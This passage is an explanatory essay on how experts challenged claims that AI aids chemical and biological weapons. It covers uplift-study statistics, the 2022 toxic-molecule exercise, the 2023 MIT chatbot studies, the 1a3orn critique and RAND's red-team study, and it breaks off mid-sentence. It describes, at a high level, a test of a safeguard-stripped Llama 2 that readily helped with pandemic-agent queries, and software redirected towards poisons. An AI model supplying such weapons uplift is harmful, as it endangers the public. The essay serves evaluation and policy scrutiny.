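# How domain experts have challenged claims about dangerous AI capabilities, and what changed as a result

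## What a dangerous-capability claim says and how specialists can contest it

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause serious harm. Since 2022, AI companies, think tanks and academics have made many claims about whether AI systems can help people make weapons, break into computers or sway elections. Companies use these claims to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and the European Union, New York and California have passed laws that require developers to test their most advanced models or to report on the tests. Domain experts, meaning people with working experience in the field where the harm would occur, have often objected to the claims, some because they think the danger is overstated and others because they think it is understated.

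### From a test score to harm

Someone who claims that a chatbot helps amateurs make a virus is usually asserting four things: that the chatbot can provide accurate information about the relevant biology, that amateurs do better with it than without it, that they would succeed in a real laboratory, and that harm would follow. Any of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

Evidence about what a chatbot knows comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that the same model can score very differently depending on elicitation, the effort, tools and instructions that testers use to get its best performance. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak, that the elicitation was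 poor, or that the model refused to answer. A refusal offers little reassurance if a determined user could get round it.

A model that answers benchmark questions correctly may still not help an amateur. Specialists write most of these questions in technical language, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a novice may not know what to ask next or may not notice a wrong answer. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, in which they typically assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the results. The design in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds a test of the AI working alone, to separate what it can do by itself from what it and a person achieve together.

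Most published studies of this kind on biological threats have assessed only written plans or answers to questions. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from colleagues. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, distinguishes three kinds: muscle memory, expert judgement that somebody could write down but seldom does, and knowledge spread across a team. An amateur would also need to obtain materials, equipment and premises without attracting attention. Tests of election influence and hacking can differ from real conditions too. A message that changes survey answers may not change votes, and a program that breaks into a practice machine may fail against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

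Harm also depends on who is trying to cause it. Nobody can test that by experiment, so analysts reason about it with a threat model, an explicit account of who would cause the harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a small group with about $15,000 in total, whose members each have at most an undergraduate science degree.

Unless a study describes its participants, "amateurs" could mean people with very different levels of training. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, required participants in the biology and chemistry exercises to have passed at least one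 college-level course in the subject but not to have finished a degree in it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) relied on people's own accounts of their background, and 47 of its 57 "novices" had a scientific or technical education and could program. A result for one of these groups may not hold for the others.

Many disputes arise because the evidence concerns an early link in this chain and the claim concerns the last one. In 2022, for example, a piece of software generated a list of 40,000 toxic molecules. The list is evidence about the software, but a chemist is better placed than a programmer to judge how much it means for the making of chemical weapons.

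### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. It can be zero or negative. Others use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute has meant help to bad actors in particular, and OpenAI has occasionally meant a model's improvement over the previous one.

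Suppose 10 percent of amateurs complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15 percent complete it with the internet and AI. This result can be described accurately in several ways. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or one more success for every twenty people. As a ratio it is 1.5, so a newspaper could report that AI makes amateurs "50 percent more likely to succeed". A sceptic could reply that the failure rate fell only from 90 to 85 percent and that most amateurs fail either way.

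Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on the other steps in the chain. If the task is one of two independent steps, and the other, where AI is no help, succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the chance of completing both rises from 0.1 percent to 0.15 percent. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference has shrunk to 0.05 percentage points. That would mean about five more successes if ten thousand people tried, but almost certainly no change if only a hundred did. The number of people who would try is part of the threat model, and no laboratory study can measure it.

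The maximum score also limits how large a ratio can be when the comparison group already does fairly well. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, noticed this problem in the AI developer Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of an internet group that scored 25 percent, which seems to require a score of 125 percent. Ho and Berg allowed that this could make sense if the scale runs past 100, but Anthropic had not published its range.

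So far the example has treated 10 and 15 percent as the true success rates, but a researcher sees only a sample. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is two successes against three. In about two out of five such studies, the AI group would do no better than the internet group by chance, even though the AI really helps. Even 100 people in each group would be too few to settle whether the AI helps. If 10 succeed in the internet group and 15 in the AI group, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 4 percentage points worse with AI to 14 points better.

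Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The study with a hundred people in each group has a power of about 20 percent. To reach the customary 80 percent, the researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group. Recruiting that many is easy for an online survey but very hard for a study that requires weeks of laboratory work.

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant difference. When power is low, a null result is likely whether or not the AI helps, so it does not prove that the AI has no effect. In a trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group finished the main sequence of laboratory tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't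 LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that some readers took the outcome as confirmation that tacit knowledge stops amateurs, and others as a sign that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. The completion rates alone do not show which reading is right.

Descriptive studies are a possible alternative to larger trials. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study that aims to describe how AI changes people's work need not follow the usual sample-size rules as strictly as one that tests a hypothesis. This looser standard is reasonable for learning where AI helps, but such a study is less useful to a company or government deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

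### Baseline, realism and expertise

Specialists contest capability claims mainly on three grounds. One is the baseline, the comparison against which researchers judge a result. If a chatbot gives an amateur correct instructions that are also on the first page of internet search results, it has added little. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepts this principle and names the internet as the proper comparison because it is the alternative people can reach most easily.

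Choosing the comparison is difficult. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that some gave their comparison group a basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. Even an "internet only" comparison has become artificial, because search engines now show AI summaries to everyone and Hong and colleagues had to block them.

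A poor baseline can distort a claim in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues warn that human experts who sit a test with too little time, too few tools or no reason to try will score badly, making the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that compares each new model only with recent ones may report a series of small steps and miss a large total change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem.

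Realism is how closely the task in the study resembles the real one, and the match is never complete. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they substitute a harmless one, and they recruit students in place of terrorists. Ho and Berg note that a laboratory study may overestimate uplift if the substitute task is too simple or if the organisers provide equipment that real attackers would struggle to get. It may underestimate uplift because real attackers could have more time and stronger motives than paid volunteers. Paper exercises attract the most suspicion, and many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted found them "highly dubious" as a proxy for realistic threats.

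Claims that a model *cannot* do something are also limited by what was tested. A researcher who finds no uplift on one route to a weapon has learned nothing about the untested routes, as another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Easy tests support such claims better than hard ones, because a model that fails an easy test after a serious effort at elicitation probably lacks the ability. Passing an easy test doesn't settle whether the model has it.

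Finally, specialists can question the expertise of the people who wrote the test, graded the answers and decided what the grades meant. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to publish the number of graders, their qualifications, how far they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a machine. No single expert knows every step needed to cause harm. Gupta and colleagues used one panel to judge the technical steps of participants' plans and another to judge whether the security forces would have stopped the plot. An excellent virologist may have no basis for the second judgement. Graders without the right background can give marks to fluent nonsense or overlook an answer that would alarm a specialist.

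Ho and Berg observe that a developer may have an incentive to test its own model too lightly, because a finding of danger brings delay and extra safeguards. A company that sells protection against the danger has the opposite incentive.

### Who objects

Practitioners know which steps are hard because they have failed at them, but this does not necessarily lead them to play down the danger. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, which designs biological tests for AI models, and four co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people suppose. They say that basic techniques take days or weeks to learn and that only expert judgement takes years. SecureBio's work presupposes that the risk is serious, which is relevant context but does not refute the argument.

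Scholars who study a field's history know what happened when states and terrorist groups tried to build weapons, or when campaigns tried new methods of persuasion. They can comment on the later links of the chain, which experiments do not cover, though most of their cases predate the technology in question. Statisticians who know nothing about viruses can still show that a study was too small to support its conclusion.

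Commercial rivals are often among the best-informed critics, particularly in computer security, but they gain if a competitor's claim is discredited. Lay readers can also be right. Anyone can see that a study has no comparison group, and Ho and Berg's question about the 125 percent takes only arithmetic. But outsiders usually cannot judge whether a step that looks difficult on paper is difficult in practice.

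The categories overlap. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far test scores are from an estimate of real danger. Turner had by then spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, including time at a government contractor and a university.

### How a dispute can end

Disputes over capability claims have five possible endings, and one dispute can have more than one of them.

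- Withdrawal: the authors or the publisher take the claim back. This is an admission that the evidence was inadequate. The danger may still exist.
- A narrower claim: the authors keep their result and say less about it. "Helps amateurs make a virus" might become "helped science students write better plans in a two-day exercise".
- A better experiment: somebody runs the study that the critics asked for, with the missing comparison group or in a real laboratory. The result can favour either side, or it can leave the question open because the new study was too small.
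- Being overtaken by newer models: the argument about the old model loses its practical importance. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, found in November 2026 that current models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled Hong and colleagues' volunteers a year earlier. This happens often, because researchers have to recruit new people to repeat an uplift study on a new model. It does not show who was right about the old one.
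- No resolution: the two sides disagree about a link that nobody can test, or the evidence stays secret. Developers often leave out the details of their studies for reasons of security or commerce. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that a reader of a company's report often cannot tell whether the participants had a day for the task or a week.

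## Chemical weapons: the 40,000 toxic molecules of 2022

In March 2022 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a short commentary by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins about a computer program for designing medicines. When Urbina and Ekins set the program to look for poisons instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons such as the nerve agent VX, one of the most toxic of the twentieth century. The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world reported the story, and several specialists objected that a list of predictions is far from being a weapon.

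### The exercise

Urbina and Ekins work for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how somebody might misuse its technology. The authors wrote that they had never thought about this before. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ekins and Urbina soon came up with a demonstration. Their two co-authors came from the security field. Lentzos works in the war studies department of King's College London, and Invernizzi works at Spiez Laboratory but contributed in a personal capacity.

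The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them to guide its search. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the exercise, the researchers awarded points for predicted toxicity instead, which Urbina told Chemistry World meant flipping one inequality symbol in the code. They also steered the search towards compounds like VX. To predict toxicity, they used a model of the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison.

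The 40,000 molecules are those that scored within a threshold the researchers had chosen. The commentary does not report how many of them scored as more toxic than VX. Urbina said it was "a decent number", so it is a misreading to call all 40,000 deadlier than VX.

The exercise is good evidence that people can redirect drug-design software towards poisons with very little effort, and even the critics accepted this. Chris von Csefalvay, a computational epidemiologist who has also written about machine learning in drug design, wrote the most detailed critical response, *A different shade of grey* (2022). It called the commentary an example of "trivial genius", because everyone in the field already knew that a program built to reduce toxicity could be made to increase it. Shahar Avin, a risk specialist at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock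 surprised him more than the finding did.

The company did not make any of the new molecules, measure their toxicity or check whether anyone could make them. The commentary also does not examine whether they would remain stable or how an attacker would deliver them. It nevertheless concludes that a machine able to create a deadly chemical weapon without human help is "entirely feasible". Most of the criticism concerns the steps between the list of molecules and that conclusion.

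### The reliability of the predictions

A toxicity model learns from measured substances and is most reliable for molecules that resemble them. According to the commentary, MegaSyn's proposals lay in an entirely separate region from the measured substances, which were mainly pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs. The model was therefore extrapolating, which is a reason to trust its scores less, though the authors treated the separation as part of what made the result striking.

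Ekins's main evidence that the scores were meaningful was that the program had rediscovered VX and its close relatives, although its training data contained none of these agents. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a blog post written soon after publication, he called this "validation and a stopping point". The validation is weaker than it may appear, because the researchers had aimed the search at compounds like VX. A program can also find a known poison without being able to rank unknown ones correctly.

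Urbina accepted that the list would contain false positives, but told Chemistry World that there was "definitely a real possibility" of something on it being more potent than VX. The commentary gives no error rates for molecules of this type, but a hypothetical example shows how both statements could be true. Suppose that one in every thousand of the 40,000 molecules is more toxic than VX, and that the model correctly flags 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would then flag about 36 molecules correctly and 2,000 incorrectly. Someone would have to make and test more than fifty flagged molecules, on average, to find one that was more toxic than VX.

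Many of the new molecules could be non-toxic. Sciencebase's blog post *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents* (the title continues "but probably not") went further and raised the possibility that none of the compounds is toxic at all, which cannot be right because VX was on the list. *Underestimations in the In Silico-Predicted Toxicities of V-Agents* (2023) found that software rated nerve agents of the VX family as less toxic than they are, so poor predictions could also miss dangerous compounds.

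### Making a compound and using it

Even with a correct prediction of toxicity, an attacker would still have to make the molecule. Von Csefalvay pointed out that no model could reliably judge whether making a given compound was feasible or affordable. Drug companies face the same problem when some candidates do well in the laboratory, and even in clinical trials, but turn out to be uneconomical to produce on a large scale. Chris Bassil, a doctoral and medical student who studies drug resistance in cancer, also drew a comparison with drugs in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. He argued that the obstacles that have kept AI from producing miracle cures, including stability, raw materials and manufacturing, would probably also keep it from producing apocalyptic poisons, at least in the near term.

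"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" had already acknowledged that some expertise in chemistry or toxicology was still necessary, but suggested that other software and commercial laboratories could supply many of the missing steps. It did not test whether they could.

A weapon must also meet requirements that a toxicity score does not measure. It needs suitable physical properties, and it must be stable enough to survive until use but not so stable that it contaminates the ground for generations. Von Csefalvay noted that a weapons designer might therefore prefer a less toxic substance that is easier to produce reliably.

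Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist and former head of the laboratory of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), supports this with the history of state programmes. In a chapter for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), he observes that the states with chemical arsenals in the cold war produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. Designing an effective chemical weapon may therefore be as hard as designing an effective drug. Islamic State struggled with the steps after design. Despite considerable resources, it made a chemical agent of poor quality and had little success in using it.

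Blum had criticised the 2022 commentary himself, but he directs this history at Vijay Pande, who dismissed the commentary too easily. Pande, a Stanford professor who runs a life-sciences fund of more than $3 billion at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had written that molecules are easily toxic and that AI finding toxic ones was nothing new or scary. Blum replies that toxicity is relative and that chemical weapons are exceedingly toxic. Pande's observation explains why drug design is hard, but it is weak evidence of how easily software could find something comparable to VX. Pande also had a financial interest in keeping regulation away from AI in medicine.

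### Whether an attacker needs a new agent

The strongest objection to the alarm is that attackers have little need for new agents, even if every prediction about them is correct. Von Csefalvay saw no reason for anyone to seek a nerve agent more lethal than VX, because the existing ones are lethal enough. A known agent also makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes about scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that it was unclear whether more toxic compounds would make "any qualitative difference". For its attacks in 1994 and 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which German chemists had discovered in the 1930s.

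Blum made the same case in June 2022 in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* letter titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". By September, Invernizzi, who had co-written the commentary, had accepted part of it. Invernizzi and three colleagues, all of whom gave Spiez Laboratory as an affiliation, published *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). They still called the experiment a wake-up call, but they cited Blum and agreed that an attacker would find it easier to use established knowledge about traditional agents than to develop something new. They also noted that 3D printing had raised similar fears about weapons equipment, which had so far not come true.

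How far this settles the matter depends on who the attacker is. Blum's 2025 chapter treats terrorists and governments separately. A terrorist group has little money and must work in secret, so it is unlikely to invent, produce and test a new substance. AI would be more useful to it as a guide to existing methods. A government has more time and can hide research inside an apparently ordinary drug company. Blum thinks governments may become more interested in less lethal agents, such as irritants and incapacitants, and that AI could help develop them. A list of molecules ranked by lethality is poor evidence about either of these uses of AI.

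### The authors' replies

Ekins immediately conceded much of the technical criticism. In his blog post, he described the work as "incredibly preliminary" and stressed that the company had not made or tested anything. He wrote that its purpose was to warn an industry where companies are under pressure to make the molecules their software proposes, and where some may have nobody to tell them to stop.

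He also explained that the commentary lacked detail because the authors had held back information and the journal and its reviewers then asked for further cuts. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins adds that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the journal accidentally released it before telling the authors. The company has refused emailed requests for the molecules. This secrecy is sensible, but as Blum notes, it prevents anyone else from investigating how toxic the compounds really are.

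In July 2022, a month after Blum's letter, the same journal published *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), by the original four authors. "Dual use" describes research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The four later published more about the experiment and made ten recommendations, including ethics training, restricted access to design software, and regulation.

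Officials paid attention. Ekins's slides record contact with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022, and a talk in June to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They also list a phone call from the FBI. In July 2024 he spoke at a seminar of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which then had a chemical security branch. According to his slides for that event, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (2024), the company had won more than 20 grants, worth about $21.2 million, since 2016. The publicity may have helped its business, though a public backlash against AI-designed drugs would have hurt it.

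Von Csefalvay disagreed most strongly about policy. He thought the authors had not shown that a problem existed, and that the headlines might lead to rules that hampered legitimate research without stopping a determined government. Ekins came to share some of this unease. In later slides he still calls for oversight, but he also asks whether restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science, and whether the exercise should have happened.

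### Getting round the controls

The best argument on the other side is that software could help people get around controls on ingredients. In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the chemist and science writer Ash Jogalekar (2025) accepts that known nerve agents are deadly enough, but argues that amateurs have not made them because governments restrict and monitor the ingredients. The controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, rely on lists of specific substances. Jogalekar fears that software could suggest alternatives that are not on the lists, and that chatbots will make such software usable by people without specialist training.

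This is a serious answer to the claim that attackers do not need anything new. Von Csefalvay had conceded that attackers would be interested in an agent made without listed substances, but denied that the 2022 models could help find one. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but inspectors and customs officers have more trouble spotting unlisted ones.

Jogalekar's evidence is weaker than his argument. He reports no experiment in which software helped anyone get round the controls. He writes that the 2022 exercise "found over 40,000 analogs" of VX and that more than a few would "assuredly" be at least as toxic, but nobody has measured their toxicity. He concludes, more cautiously, that AI makes the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable".

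Mariella Steinöcker has since tested part of the idea in a small laboratory study for her master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, which she wrote in cooperation with the Austrian army's centre for defence against chemical and other unconventional weapons. She presented the results to an OPCW working group on AI in September 2025. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), she compared six programs that suggest how to make a given chemical, using two substances relevant to the treaty. The programs produced 34 suggestions, and she tried four. Some worked, and others failed because the results were not reproducible, technical standards were too low, or the software was wrong.

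Steinöcker judged that several of the 34 suggestions would in principle require only basic laboratory skills, and warned that better software was lowering the barriers to misuse. Her results support Jogalekar more strongly than the 40,000 predictions do, because she checked the software's output against real chemistry. But four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so it did not measure uplift, and it stopped well short of producing a weapon.

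Members of the working group who discussed automated laboratories concluded that handling toxic chemicals still takes substantial human expertise, which limits the immediate risk. The full group included an officer from the Austrian defence centre and employees of Google DeepMind and the chemistry software company Chemical.AI, so it had relevant knowledge and some commercial ties.

The OPCW had set up the group in January 2025, after an October 2024 conference on AI in Rabat that OPCW (2025) calls "pioneering". The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026. According to a presentation by OPCW (2026), the report has 120 pages and makes 16 recommendations. The group's remit was much wider than the 2022 exercise and included using AI to detect chemical weapons and train inspectors.

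The commentary is harder to link to a binding rule. The talks and briefings show that officials took an interest, but not that the law changed. In 2025, Blum was still advising the European Union to prepare new rules but not bring them into force until the risks were clearer. He wanted it to fund replicable studies first, since most of what was known came from thought experiments and small projects.

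### The figure after 2022

*Nature Machine Intelligence* has not retracted or corrected the commentary, and the criticism gave it little reason to, since nobody has shown that the program failed to produce the list. The main result of the dispute was a narrower claim. Ekins, the Spiez specialists and several critics largely agree that drug-design software is easy to use for designing poisons and that the toxicity of the new molecules is unknown.

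Many people who repeat the number leave out that it counts predictions. In April 2022 a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the exercise as "the creation of novel chemical warfare agents". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, wrote in a policy paper that the software "was able to find 40,000 toxins" and inferred that AI may "democratize the ability to create chemical weapons". Both accounts present predicted molecules as actual substances and omit the steps that the chemists considered hardest.

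*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of cancer-drug design published in October, gives a more careful account of the toxic molecules. It says the exercise demonstrated "the ease of that redirection" but did not test whether the structures were toxic. The review still considers the hazard serious because people can easily redirect drug-design software, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic.

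## Biological weapons: the 2023 studies that had no internet-only comparison

The argument about dangerous capabilities moved from specialist software to chatbots, which anyone can question in plain English. In 2023 two studies linked to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that chatbots could take people much of the way towards a plan for obtaining a pandemic virus. Neither study had a comparison group that used only the internet, so neither could show how much the chatbots had added. RAND included such a group in its own study, and in January 2024 it reported no significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot and those written without one. All three studies tested models from 2023, which developers have long since replaced.

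### A class and a hackathon

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a one-hour exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Three groups of three or four non-scientists asked GPT-4, Bard and other chatbots to help them identify and acquire an agent likely to cause a pandemic. People with graduate-level scientific training did not take part. The students already knew about deliberate pandemics from earlier talks by experts, and they could use search engines on their own devices.

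The chatbots named four viruses that specialists regard as potential pandemic threats and gave general advice on how to obtain them. They answered most questions without objecting. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, chatbots will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was an especially likely way to do so. They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise. They had no detailed records and relied on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

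They wanted independent specialists to evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous publications out of the training data, and estimated that these made up less than 1 percent of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Finally, they wanted companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, which would be useful whether or not chatbots help attackers. Esvelt was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers such screening, and with SecureBio.

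In October 2023 the same circle of researchers published a more structured test. The title of the paper, by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), asks whether releasing the weights of future chatbots will give many people access to pandemic agents. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone could download the model and alter it. The researchers recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to question the original model and a version without its safeguards. The participants had to find out how feasible it would be to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while making their pretended malicious purpose obvious. The researchers chose this virus because people's immunity to its modern descendants makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

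The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need. Nobody found all of it within one to three hours, though one participant came very close. Participants lost considerable time to invented references and other errors.

When participants missed an item, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the answer. This is evidence of what an expert could get from the model, but not of what a novice could.

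Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release model weights, or fail to keep them secure, to be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, much as owners of nuclear plants are liable for accidents. Developers would also have to carry insurance, and insurers would charge more for models more capable in biology. The proposal did not include a ban on releasing weights. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on risks from AI, paid for the study.

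The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. This is a sensible way to test whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights. But the question in the paper's title is about access to pandemic agents, and the answer depends on how far the same 17 people would have got with neither model.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that chatbots simplify it and gather it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This is plausible, but it is a claim about speed and convenience, which an internet-only group could have tested.

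### "Propaganda or Science"

The most detailed critique was *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer who cited no training in biology, was worried about restrictions on open-source AI. The essay began with a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper arguing that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn looked up every source the paper gave for biological risk and found that much of the evidence traced back to the MIT classroom exercise.

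1a3orn asked for evidence that chatbots provide information people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, and for evidence that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. With nuclear weapons, for example, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

Soice and colleagues had no evidence on either point. 1a3orn reported that a handful of Google searches turned up most of the information that had alarmed them. The challenge was fair, but the searches were a poor test because someone who has just read the paper knows what to look for. 1a3orn also rewrote Gopal and colleagues' defence with Google as the new technology, to show that the same reasoning would count against search engines.

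1a3orn supposed in the essay that information might be 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a weapon, and that a chatbot could therefore remove only that much. This treats obstacles as if they add up. When every step is necessary, raising the chance of completing one raises the overall chance of success in the same proportion, even if that chance remains tiny. 1a3orn was therefore right to ask about the other steps, but a percentage of the difficulty is a poor way to measure them.

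The essay's strongest point was about how other organisations had used the classroom exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had cited the exercise to support a statement that chatbots provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. But Soice and colleagues had written that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory protocol.

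The accusation of propaganda was harder to support. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might be paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the foundation hardly ever told grantees what to study. Someone else pointed out that it had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written a paper explaining why knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, which 1a3orn had cited approvingly. 1a3orn then made the essay's ending more tentative.

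### The replies

One of Gopal's co-authors, speaking personally, conceded the main point in a reply to *Propaganda or Science*. The co-author agreed that a Google-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed including such a group before the hackathon but decided against it, and was considering whether to add one afterwards.

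The co-author still defended the warning about future models, arguing that chatbots were becoming cheap tutors that could answer the questions a newcomer to a laboratory would ask a senior graduate student. The co-author added that anyone who expected chatbots to speed up drug research over the next three to ten years should explain why weapons research would be different. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened at the hackathon.

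Other readers disputed how much a tutor would matter. One with a degree in molecular biology thought that most of the barriers were practical, and worried more about people who already had laboratory training than about novices with a chatbot. Responding to a different part of the essay, a SecureBio employee whose work Open Philanthropy funded wrote that specialists in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and that outsiders cannot make sense of their views without allowing for it. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret evidence must be above reproach in the evidence they do show.

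Several people also objected that the governance paper had not called for a ban on existing models, and a footnote in it said the authors did not claim those models were already too risky. One of its co-authors nevertheless accepted the criticism of its biological sources. Others pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and insurance. 1a3orn thought this would amount to a ban in practice, because hardly anyone would have released open-source software in 1995 if the law had required catastrophe insurance.

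The most general defence was that governments have to act under uncertainty. One reader thought the hackathon, despite its flaws, justified temporary rules while researchers did better studies. When someone objected that the hackathon contained no evidence of increased risk, this reader replied using a broad definition of evidence, which includes any result that is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not.

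The two MIT studies barely pass that test. The chatbots could have given useless answers, so the fact that they gave some good ones makes the danger slightly more credible. But the studies provide almost no evidence on whether chatbots help more than a search engine, which is the disputed point, because the class would have gone the same way if a search engine had been just as useful. Precaution may still be justified when a mistake could kill millions of people, but the case for it then rests on the scale of the possible harm and on forecasts about later models, and the studies add little to either. 1a3orn also doubted that temporary rules would stay temporary.

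### RAND adds an internet-only group

RAND was already running a study with an internet-only comparison. In October 2023, Mouton, Lucas and Guest's interim report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported that AI could generate "concerning text" and left its practical effect to future research. RAND's newsletter presented this with some alarm, and RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) warned that attacks like those that had once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI.

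Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the final report in January under the same main title. They had trained as an engineer, a political scientist and a social statistician, respectively. They had organised a red-team exercise, in which people play attackers. The 45 participants came from RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They worked in teams of three, ideally with a strategist, a biologist and someone experienced with language models.

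The main experiment had twelve teams. The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for up to 80 hours.

Eight graders, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored separately, met for two days to discuss their differences, and then gave final scores. Two of the graders worked for RAND and two for Gryphon, the organisations that had also supplied the participants. The report does not say whether the graders knew which teams had used a chatbot.

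Each plan received separate scores for biological and operational feasibility, and its overall viability was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets only 2.2 overall, compared with 3 for a plan that scores 3 on both, because even an excellent operation fails if the biological agent doesn't work. The average scores were as follows.

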